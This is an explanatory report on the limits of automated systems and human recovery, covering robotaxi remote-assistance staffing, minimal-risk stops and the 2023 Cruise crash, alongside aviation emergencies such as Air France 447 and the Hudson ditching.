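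A hypothetical example shows how requests for help can arrive faster than people can answer them. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut. If each assistant answers two requests a minute, together they clear 140. If 2,500 cars each ask once every ten minutes, they send 250 requests a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 110 cars a minute.

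At that pace the whole fleet would be waiting after 23 minutes. But a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't reach the next junction and ask again, so growth slows. With $Q$ cars waiting, only $2500-Q$ are still moving, and the backlog grows each minute by

$$\frac{2500-Q}{10}-140 = 110-\frac{Q}{10}.$$

About 700 cars are waiting after ten minutes and about 1,050 after half an hour. The queue stops growing only when 1,100 cars, or 44 per cent of the fleet, are standing in the road. The 1,400 cars still moving then send 140 requests a minute, which is exactly as many as the assistants can handle, and each request takes almost eight minutes.

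The staffing would have looked generous the day before the power cut. If each car normally asks for help once every 100 minutes, an average of 25 requests arrive each minute, and the assistants are busy 18 per cent of the time. As long as the cars ask for unrelated reasons, chance alone will rarely push the number of requests in a minute above 40. A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to ask at once, and the average of 36 cars per assistant doesn't show how the system will cope with that.

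This can happen even when the total number of requests isn't large. If the requests had arrived evenly, 70 people each giving two answers a minute could have dealt with one from each of the 7,000 crossings in 50 minutes. The real situation differed from the invented one. The power cut affected only the cars in one city, but a car there might have met one dead signal after another. Waymo also sends each request to someone certified for that type, so fewer than 70 people may have been able to answer.

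A company can clear such a queue by hiring more people or by having the cars request help less often. In the example, 140 assistants would keep up, and so would the original 70 if each car requested help once every 20 minutes instead of every ten. Waymo chose to change the cars. It said that it had designed the confirmation checks for its early operations, was adapting them to its present size, and would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". That is a sensible fix for situations that the cars can already handle. But Koopman warns that pressure to reduce requests can reduce safety, because a car may then carry on when it should have requested help. In the formula above, fewer requests can mean a lower $a$. If the cars request help more readily, the company needs more people in reserve for when they all do so at once.

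An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut, since the cars would also face rubble and closed roads, and might lose their connection. Koopman and Missy Cummings both want companies to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, also wants backup staff for remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

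Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) describes a law California has since passed on such disruptions. From July 2028, companies must have local technicians who can deal with obstructions, and must tell cities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure. They may face fines if a vehicle hampers emergency services for more than 30 minutes. The state's motor vehicle department will set the required response times.

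### Advising a car and driving it

Most of the companies that answered Markey said their remote staff can only advise. Waymo's assistants answer questions and suggest paths, but the car's software decides what to do. Waymo does have a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but it says nobody has used it outside training.

Tesla goes further, letting its staff change a car's path and nudge it forwards or backwards a short distance, as well as give advice. As a last resort, they can drive the car remotely, taking control at 2 miles an hour or less and then driving at up to 10. In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a company employee to reach it. In the terms used for the warehouse, remote driving is mainly a tool for manual recovery.

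The delays in the table come from the letters and the companies' later correspondence with Markey's office. They cover only the time a signal takes to travel.

| Company | Most direct thing remote staff can do | Published one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Suggest a path; the 2 mph tool in rare cases | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | None |
| Aurora | Give advice | None |
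| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give structured advice | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

These delays matter most for remote driving. Some researchers consider a delay of 300 milliseconds enough to make remote driving dangerous, and at 10 miles an hour a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. When a stationary car asks a question, the person's thinking time is far longer than the delay. The scene may change while they are thinking, so the car has to detect the change by itself before it moves.

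### The missing numbers

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its assistants step in. Waymo wrote that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", and that it considers the raw number of requests uninformative because the software settles the vast majority before anyone replies. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and Waymo also withheld that figure, as a trade secret. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6 per cent. These are shares of all interactions, so the total number could have risen or fallen.

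None of the letters gives an error rate either. If assistants gave 100,000 answers a week and made one mistake in 10,000, there would be ten wrong answers a week, but neither figure is public. The total number of answers is also hard to estimate from the staffing numbers. At two answers a minute, 70 people working round the clock could give 1.4 million answers a week, or about 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips, but the true figure could be almost anything below that.

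Tesla, like Waymo, said it was protecting trade secrets. Cummings suspects another motive, and Futurism quotes her as saying that the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Both explanations could be true. Without the figures, outsiders cannot estimate $a$ or $c$ for any of these fleets.

### Do assistants have a safety role?

The companies argue that their assistants are not critical to safety, because the software drives at all times and can manage without them. Aurora's design requires that a truck be no less safe if nobody answers its request. The truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars don't rely on assistants to avoid collisions in real time. It also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's practices followed industry guidance and checked that its assistants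 were not remote drivers.

These arguments deal with cases where the person doesn't answer. In Austin, the person answered, but the answer was wrong. A car designed to stay safe while it waits can still do something dangerous if it follows a wrong answer.

Koopman judges the remote person's role by whether their decisions can hurt somebody, regardless of whether they have a steering wheel. He lists decisions that companies may leave to assistants: what a police officer's gesture means, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, when a car may enter the oncoming lane, and whether it may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. He would call all remote assistance that involves vehicle motion "driving". Cummings also rejects the idea that the job is peripheral. In her view, the whole point of remote staff is to be there when the system doesn't respond as it should.

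Koopman is also concerned about accountability. Someone who phones a friend for advice is still answerable for what they do with it, but a computer can't be. If the company also says that the assistant isn't responsible, there may be nobody to hold to account, and the company may have less reason to pay for skilled staff. He would make the manufacturer answer for any bad advice its software accepts. He advises against blaming the assistants, who could end up taking the blame for faults in the system.

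The Austin and red-light cases disprove the claim that assistants cannot affect safety. They don't show that remote assistance makes driving more dangerous overall, because its successes, like those of other human interventions, are hard to count. Waymo reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. But that is the company's own figure, and it covers the cars and their assistants together, so it doesn't isolate the assistants' effect.

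Assistants also act after harm has occurred. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a child on foot. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries, so the call may have made little difference here, but calling an ambulance is plainly a safety task. Waymo gives such work to a separate American team of its most experienced assistants, who also deal with the police and arrange towing.

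The new Californian law makes a distinction closer to the one the companies make. Infobae reports that it separates people who can drive a vehicle remotely from staff who only send guidance or commands, and requires the remote drivers to be based in the United States and hold an American driving licence. That requirement would apply to someone who moves an empty Tesla at walking pace, but not to the assistant who told the taxi in Austin that there was no school bus with active signals.

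## Is an automatic stop safe?

Some cars stop to ask a remote assistant a question. Many designs also stop the car whenever the software encounters something it can't handle, and leave people to deal with whatever remains. This works if the car stops somewhere harmless. But the software needs an accurate model of the car's situation to choose such a place, and an out-of-model hazard is a sign that its model may be inaccurate.

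### What "minimal risk" means

Most standards on the subject take their definition of a *minimal risk condition* from J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering society SAE International. The condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is what the automated driving system does to get there. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard for these manoeuvres, describes them as the system's last resort. The car should stop in the safest way it can, even if a quicker one exists, and it may break traffic rules to do so. Once the manoeuvre has started, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself.

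The simplest type is a *straight stop*, in which the car brakes in a straight line, so on a bend it may end up partly outside its lane. In an *in-lane stop*, it also steers to stay in its lane. Both usually leave the car in the way of traffic. A *road-shoulder stop* gets it out of the way, but only if the car can find a clear path to the shoulder. Detecting the failure and deciding to begin the manoeuvre matter most when a failure is silent, but the standard doesn't cover how a system should do either, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the possible triggers.

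*Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) reports how the British standards body BSI ranks stopping places by risk. Designated parking areas are safest, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks a traffic lane is the riskiest. BSI's term *minimal risk event* covers the stopped state, the manoeuvre and its trigger, so a designer who uses it has to count the danger of driving to a safe place as well as the danger of being stopped there.

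The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argues that "minimal risk condition" has two meanings. What he calls the *attainable* condition is the best state a particular system can reach with whatever still works. The *expected* condition is the state a properly working system would reach with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, because no software could get the car to the shoulder. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the best it can do, although this falls short of the expected condition.

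Smith's distinction matters because, under the attainable meaning, a car that can only stop in its lane always achieves its minimal risk condition. A manufacturer could lower the standard by leaving out a backup power supply. Smith would therefore require the car to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road, or a fault in a part of the vehicle other than its driving system, prevents it.

### Less risk, but for how long?

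Even a stop that meets Smith's floor only reduces risk relative to driving on. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite work by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who judge a stopped position by how often cars end up there, how risky it is and how soon somebody resolves it. If a fleet makes $f$ such stops a year, each manoeuvre has a chance $m$ of causing a collision, and a stationary car has a small chance $\lambda$ of being hit in each of the $T$ minutes it waits, the expected number of collisions is roughly

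$$f\,(m+\lambda T).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet makes 1,000 stops a year on city streets, $m$ is 1 in 10,000 and $\lambda$ is 1 in 100,000. The fleet can expect 0.15 collisions a year if help takes five minutes and 0.7 if it takes an hour. In a motorway lane where $\lambda$ is a hundred times higher, five-minute waits would lead to about five collisions a year. A remote operator or a recovery crew can reduce $T$, but they act too late to change $m$.

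Moving the car can also make things worse. Writing about privately owned cars, Kröger and Brettin consider an operator trying to move a faulty car from a motorway lane to the shoulder. The connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. The operator may have to choose between two unacceptable risks. Kröger and Brettin suggest that perhaps a car shouldn't drive itself on roads where an emergency stop would leave it in such a position.

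### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, an automated stop by an empty robotaxi turned into a second accident. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from a law firm's investigation and an engineering firm's technical analysis, both of which Cruise had made public.

At about 9:29 p.m., the taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off across the junction. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against the signal. The times below are measured from when the taxi hit her.

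| Seconds | On the road | In the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | Soon predicts that she will cross the taxi's lane; the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Does not consider that the Nissan might hit her |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Keeps the taxi at about 18 mph |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead | Does not brake |
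| −0.3 | The taxi is almost upon her | Classifies her correctly for the last time, then brakes for "occupied space" |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her | No pedestrian recognised |
| 1.8 | The taxi stops, then moves off about 0.05 seconds later | Begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car | Registers a loss of traction |
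| 5.8 | The taxi is still dragging her | Enters a degraded mode because of the wheel slip and slows down |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | No pedestrian recognised |

When the taxi moved again, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

If the taxi had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would have avoided her. Stopping after the impact was still the right response, and the pullover caused the further harm. The software identified the type of collision from what it had been tracking just before, but she was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its laser sensors. It registered a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic. A mapping error also contributed. The manoeuvre meant to limit the damage therefore relied on the same faulty model of the car's surroundings that had failed to prevent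 the collision. In the formula for expected loss, $q$ was below zero, because acting after the impact increased the loss.

Cruder signals, which didn't require the software to detect that a woman was under the car, worked better. Just before the impact, the software no longer recognised a pedestrian, but it braked because something was in the road and might be a person. Afterwards, wheel slip cut short a pullover that could have gone on for up to 100 feet.

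BSI ranks almost anywhere at the side of the road as a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but with someone under the car, the only acceptable place was where it had already stopped. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars, which had stalled and blocked traffic, encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. After the crash, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise's claim that with the update the car "would have remained stationary". Cruise had stopped operating by the time the case closed.

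### What remote staff saw

The car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after it stopped, which left no time for anyone to intervene. According to Koopman, Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again.

The best evidence of what the remote team saw is a footnote in the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. A Cruise employee interviewed members of the team about a week after the crash. According to the employee's notes, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could see and hear the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Cruise had laid off both operators by the time the law firm learned of them. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The *Fortune* article *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went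 from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024) also reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw.

Koopman infers that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. The notes show only that the team knew the car had hit someone and was moving. An operator could have inferred the dragging from those two facts, but neither quotation mentions a person under the car. The clips that the car sent don't establish that the team knew about the dragging either. A three-second clip covered only the collision, and a 14-second clip that arrived about three minutes later also left out the dragging.

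Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for remote assistance before moving. A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, so a remote assistant with that view might have seen what the software missed. The assistant might have needed up to a minute to understand the scene, but a minute's delay to traffic is minor compared with the injuries.

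According to the law firm's report, Cruise's preparation for a meeting with federal regulators included a proposed explanation that remote assistance had characterised the crash as a minor collision, after which the car was allowed to pull over. But the remote team can't have triggered the movement, because the car set off before they connected.

A person in the driver's seat might have made more difference. Koopman thinks a supervisor there could have prevented the dragging, and perhaps slowed down before the first impact. According to the engineering firm's analysis, an alert and attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The Tempe crash showed that a person in the seat isn't always alert, but even a distracted driver would probably notice running over someone.

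The remote team could also have called an ambulance. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. A bystander called one two minutes after the crash. Firefighters arrived about six minutes later and used the car's connection to ask the remote team to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

Most of the company learned about the dragging much later. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer who had looked at data from the remote assistance centre posted a message saying that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Later that day, a Cruise employee briefed an official of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In a CPUC (2023) filing, the official recalls hearing that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance. That account makes the fallback sound as if it had worked, because it leaves out the 20 feet the car then dragged the pedestrian.

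### Blocked streets and delayed ambulances

Cars that stop and stay put can also do harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly documented cases from news reports, a California legislative hearing and submissions by San Francisco officials. It sorts the eleven entries in its table by whether the weakness lay in perception (what the vehicle recognises), planning (what it decides to do) or control (how it carries that out). Seven entries have two of these labels, so the categories are more useful for suggesting repairs than for counting causes.

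The most serious entries concern emergency services. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until first responders moved the car by hand. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital. A witness at the hearing described an earlier case in which a driverless car obstructed police on their way to a mass shooting. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that held up buses, trams and other traffic, and in 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of one neighbourhood. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. (The power cut of December 2025 produced the same problem on a larger scale.)

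The stopped car is itself the hazard for an ambulance crew, and its software may have no representation of the harm it is doing. A collision-avoidance system detects no problem because nothing touches the car. Firefighters and police officers can see the problem, but they have to reach a remote operator or learn how to move the vehicle while they are busy with an emergency, which is work the stop has shifted to them from the company's staff.

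Not all of the eleven entries are about stopping. One car was driving at night without headlights, another drove away from police officers during a traffic stop, and others drove through emergency scenes. Tandon and colleagues also describe the Cruise crash as a case where a sudden stop did more harm, but in Koopman's timeline, the dragging resulted from the car moving after it had stopped. The crash is better evidence against moving after a collision than against stopping.

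The collection can't show how often stops cause harm, because public reports don't give the total number of stops. Ten blocked ambulances would be alarming in a thousand stops but might be acceptable in ten million. The reports also overrepresent dramatic cases and cities whose officials keep records. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. The entries don't establish whether any patient fared worse because of a delay.

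### The road has to offer somewhere to stop

Many roads have no good place to stop. García and colleagues, who are highway engineers, point out that a hard shoulder may be too narrow or hemmed in by barriers, and that traffic passes close to it. They propose two kinds of refuge. An *emergency refuge lane* lies beyond the shoulder and holds several vehicles in a row. A *safe harbour* is a small parking area away from the main carriageway, for example on the unused land between the ramps of an interchange.

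The safe harbour offers more protection, but a damaged car may have to drive some distance to reach it. The refuge lane is closer, but it is still exposed to traffic and can fill up. To work out how much room a refuge lane needs, the researchers had three people drive their own cars into a parking space behind a stationary vehicle, at target speeds of 10, 20 and 30 kilometres an hour. Each car made ten attempts at each speed. The experiment tested the geometry of parking with human drivers, so it doesn't show how many crashes such lanes would prevent.

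Their work implies that a manufacturer alone can't guarantee a safe stop. The same car with the same fault might reach a refuge on one motorway and block a lane on another. A safe stopping place can also become unsafe. García and colleagues mention a car that stops for severe weather and has to move again when conditions worsen, and Kröger and Brettin warn that a shoulder with room for one car may not suit a whole fleet.

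### Machines that cannot simply stop

A robotaxi on a city street can at least stop, which allows more time to deal with a problem, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land, and its fuel limits how long it can do so. Someone or something therefore has to keep control of the aircraft while the crew works out what is wrong.

Many robots have a similar problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a legged robot may fall over if it freezes in mid-stride, and that cutting a machine's power may release its load. *ARC-2* (2026) gives the example of a robot lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. If someone withdraws the robot's permission to act halfway through, stopping may cause the injury it was meant to prevent. *ARC-2* proposes that the robot normally return the patient to a supported position before stopping. It also notes that the EU's AI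 Act calls specifically for a halt "in a safe state".

The warehouse robot might face the same problem at the bent rack. Suppose a supervisor notices the sagging shelf at 14:31 and presses the stop button when half the pallet's weight is already on the shelf. If the robot freezes, the shelf may keep bending. If it loses power and its forks drop, the rack takes the full 800 kilograms. Although the supervisor detected the hazard before it caused harm, a plain stop button may not be enough to prevent that harm.

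Sometimes even a carefully controlled stop is the wrong choice. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) deals with humanoid robots that are running or turning sharply. Beyond a certain point, the robot can no longer come to a stable stand, and trying to may be worse than a controlled fall. The paper's system learns both how to stop and how to estimate whether stopping is still possible. In simulation, it brought the robot to a stand from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting positions unlike those in its training, but not from the other 6,500 or so. Simulation is one limit on these results. Another is that the learned estimate can be wrong when a hazard falls outside what the model covers. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) raises the question of whether a robot will notice, in time to react, that a new load has made its earlier estimate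 wrong.

### The case for stopping anyway

There is still a strong argument for stopping. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and a collision at lower speed has less energy to do harm. Despite their criticism, Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin add that the speed difference between a stopped car and the traffic is smaller on urban roads than on a motorway, and that drivers on urban roads are more used to stationary vehicles.

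The evidence for this is mostly reasoning and expert judgement. Kröger and Brettin worked through five possible causes of an emergency stop in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. In most of the resulting scenarios, the car could begin the manoeuvre and stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in conditions outside its design or the traffic rules. NHTSA's document on Cruise covers 1,113 reports of a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of them involved a collision, and in each of the five the car had tried to avoid it. But Cruise identified the reports itself, and they don't separate emergency stops from ordinary braking. A proper test would compare what happens after a stop with what would have happened if the same car had driven on, and none of these works does that.

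The Cruise crash supports stopping, provided that the car then stays where it is. According to Kröger and Brettin, the ISO standard always requires human interaction before a car resumes driving, whereas EU rules also accept the system's own checks. After a collision, the ISO rule looks better because the software may be wrong about what the car has hit. But a person who gives permission remotely still depends mainly on the car's own sensors to find out what it hit.

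## Can people take over and recover after the automation fails?

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for advice, so if its automation fails, the pilots have to fly it themselves. They have an advantage over the drivers and supervisors who missed a silent hazard, because an alarm or a loud bang has usually alerted them to the problem. Even so, three airliner emergencies in less than two years ended very differently.

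| | US Airways 1549, 15 January 2009 | Air France 447, 1 June 2009 | Qantas 32, 4 November 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Geese wrecked both engines | Ice probably blocked the airspeed probes; the autopilot disconnected | An engine burst and its debris damaged many systems |
| What alerted the crew | They saw the birds and heard thuds | An autopilot alarm, but no message about unreliable airspeed | Two loud bangs |
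| Time available | About 3½ minutes until the aircraft reached the water | 46 seconds until the lasting stall warning; 4 minutes 23 seconds until impact | Nearly two hours until landing |
| What the crew did | Glided to the Hudson River | Pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled | Worked through the failures and flew back to Singapore |
| Outcome | All 155 people survived, five with serious injuries | All 228 people died | All 469 people survived |

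### A glide into the Hudson

US Airways 1549 had just taken off from LaGuardia in New York when it flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), each engine took in at least two birds of about 8 pounds. Certification tests for an engine of that size fire a single 2½-pound bird into its core.

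The captain noticed within seconds that both engines were losing power. About ten seconds after the impact, he started the auxiliary power unit, an extra source of electricity, and then took the controls from the first officer. He asked for the checklist for a double engine failure. Airbus had written the three-page checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where crews have far more time, and the crew finished about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he had no way to tell from the cockpit that they were beyond restarting.

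The crew started the auxiliary power unit even though they never reached that item on the checklist. This mattered a great deal because it kept the aircraft's *flight envelope protection* working. This software limits the pilot's commands to prevent, for example, a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin against a stall, although the captain thought he had stayed safely above it. An Airbus simulation indicated that the protection was active from 150 feet down to the water and reduced the effect of his nose-up commands. Automation that was still working therefore contributed to the landing.

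The aircraft hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed in certification, and the impact damaged the rear fuselage so badly that water came in. Few pilots would have done better. When investigators had pilots try the ditching in a simulator, 11 of 12 usable attempts hit the water more steeply than the certification target. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who came in fast and levelled off a few feet above the surface.

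The investigators also used a simulator to check whether the captain could have reached a runway. Pilots who turned back immediately after losing thrust landed at an airport in 8 of 15 usable attempts, but they knew in advance what was going to happen. In the only attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do, the pilot didn't reach a runway. The captain's choice of the river therefore looks right, although the evidence on the delay comes from one run.

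The NTSB attributes the outcome mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances". Visibility was good, the water was calm, the crew was very experienced and boats were close by. The aircraft also carried equipment for flights over open water, though this flight didn't require it. On a dark night with a swell, the same decisions might have saved far fewer people.

### An alarm without a diagnosis

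Air France 447 seemed to be in much less trouble. It was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with both engines running, and its airspeed readings would all agree again after about a minute. The BEA, the French air accident authority, gives the sequence in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain was on his rest break, and two copilots were in the cockpit. When the airspeed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot flying correctly took over at once. But he also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began to climb and lose speed.

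The other pilot remarked after 11 seconds that they had lost the speeds. He then noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. A lasting stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying responded with full thrust and more nose-up commands. When the captain returned about 50 seconds later, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute, and it kept falling until it hit the sea.

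An alarm alerted the crew to this failure, but they lost the aircraft because they neither diagnosed the problem nor controlled the flight path. Taking over after an alarm is therefore not necessarily easier than watching for trouble.

The cockpit gave the pilots little help with the diagnosis. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but did not show that the airspeed was unreliable. The BEA suggests that a crew might have worried mainly about flying too fast, because the messages included a maximum speed but no minimum. Both copilots had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but without this stream of messages.

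The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot relying on the warning alone could have concluded that lowering the nose was making the stall worse.

Crews on other flights had also distrusted this warning. The BEA reports that almost all who heard it in comparable incidents found it surprising and irrelevant. It also cites experiments in which people under a heavy workload missed alarms, especially when the sound conflicted with what they could see. Even an alarm that lasts 54 seconds, as this one did, may therefore fail to change what a person does.

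Handing over control can also be difficult between two people. One pilot in an Airbus cannot easily see how the other is moving his control stick, and this flight was at night. After 92 seconds, the second pilot took control, but the first took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain had also left the less experienced copilot in charge only implicitly. After the autopilot disconnected, leadership passed to the other copilot without either of them stating it.

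The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds after the disconnection without pilot commands. The simulated aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. This suggests that the crew initially needed to do little more than keep the wings level. The response was much more dangerous than the initial fault, as it also was when the Cruise taxi tried to pull over with a woman underneath.

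### Keeping control without knowing the cause

The BEA compared the accident with 13 other flights in which Airbus A330s or A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Altitudes mostly varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents.

These crews were not much better at diagnosis. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and neither the data nor the crews' accounts show anyone on the 13 flights carrying out the official procedure for it. The crews generally gave priority to flying the aircraft, kept it level or descended, and waited for the readings to come back. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed readings was 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

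Recovery therefore requires both keeping the system stable and finding out what is wrong with it, and a crew can succeed at the first without the second. The best first action is often one that is safe under every plausible explanation of the failure. The US Airways crew never learned how badly their engines were damaged either, but gliding to the river made sense whether or not an engine might restart.

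Doing that calmly is hard. The BEA separately describes a Brazilian TAM flight in 2003 on which both pilots also pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose reached 13 degrees up, higher than in the first ten seconds on Air France 447. But each time the stall warning sounded, the crew pushed the nose down firmly, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Both crews overreacted when startled, and the outcome depended on how they responded to the stall warning.

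Qantas 32 shows what a crew can do with more time. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes an engine failure at 7,000 feet, shortly after take-off from Singapore. Debris significantly damaged the aircraft's structure and systems. The crew heard two "almost coincident 'loud bangs'", according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* (2010), so they had no trouble noticing the failure.

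The aircraft could still fly on its other engines, and the crew kept it in the air while they spent about 50 minutes working through a long series of failure messages. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, two of them to carry out checks, so the crew could divide the work. Aviation Safety Network lists no deaths and notes that the airline later had the aircraft repaired. Centre for Aviation's *ATSB* reports only minor injuries to two people on the ground.

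The same crew might have done much worse with only three minutes. Their success depended on the aircraft staying controllable after severe damage, as engineers had designed it to do. This gave the crew a long time to act after the harm had begun, as well as before it.

### Famous rescues give no success rate

Famous cases can't show how often crews recover from emergencies. The Hudson landing and Qantas 32 are famous because they were unusual and went well, and Air France 447 is famous because everyone on board died. Suppose that 1,000 crews had faced comparable emergencies, and that people remembered only ten rescues and ten disasters. The success rate could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if the other 980 crews all failed, to 99 per cent, if they all succeeded.

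The 13 airspeed incidents are more informative, but they don't give a reliable rate either. Adding Air France 447 makes 13 successes out of 14, or 93 per cent, but the BEA chose flights for which it had crew reports and recorded data, and it left out several known incidents for lack of information. Some crews may never have reported a loss of airspeed readings that lasted a few seconds.

According to a 2005 NASA report cited by the NTSB, a review of voluntary reports by aviation staff found that crews had handled over 86 per cent of "textbook emergencies" (those with a good checklist) well, but only about 7 per cent of other emergencies. Hazards outside a system's model seem more likely to belong to the second group, since anyone who had foreseen them might have written a checklist.

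The difference is striking, although neither percentage is a survival rate. Everyone who filed these reports had survived, and an emergency can end safely even after a poor response. People may also be more likely to report an emergency that confused them than one they handled smoothly. Still, the figures support treating familiar and unfamiliar failures separately. Good performance in rehearsed engine failures does not show that a crew can deal with a failure that has no written procedure.

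### Restoring power by hand

The harm from a power cut grows while customers are without electricity, so recovering an hour sooner helps even if nobody prevented the failure. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. Lee, Assante and Conway analyse the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

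The operators knew something was wrong, and at one company they could see the cursor moving on a screen as someone else operated the breakers. But the attackers had also damaged devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, so the operators couldn't reverse the commands remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours.

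The companies restored power long before they had repaired their automation, and two months later they were still operating under restrictions. Waiting for the control systems to be repaired would have prolonged the outage. A six-hour outage for all 225,000 customers would have amounted to 1.35 million customer-hours, and each further hour would have added 225,000.

This success depended on breakers that people could operate on site and staff who knew how. A more automated distributor might have fewer of both. The case also can't show how quickly staff would have restored power if a storm had brought down the lines too, since most of the network was still intact.

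Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to contain the fault, and one attempted fix spread it to seven more servers. As on Air France 447, people misunderstood the problem and their response made it worse, even though Knight could have stopped trading, while the pilots had to keep flying.

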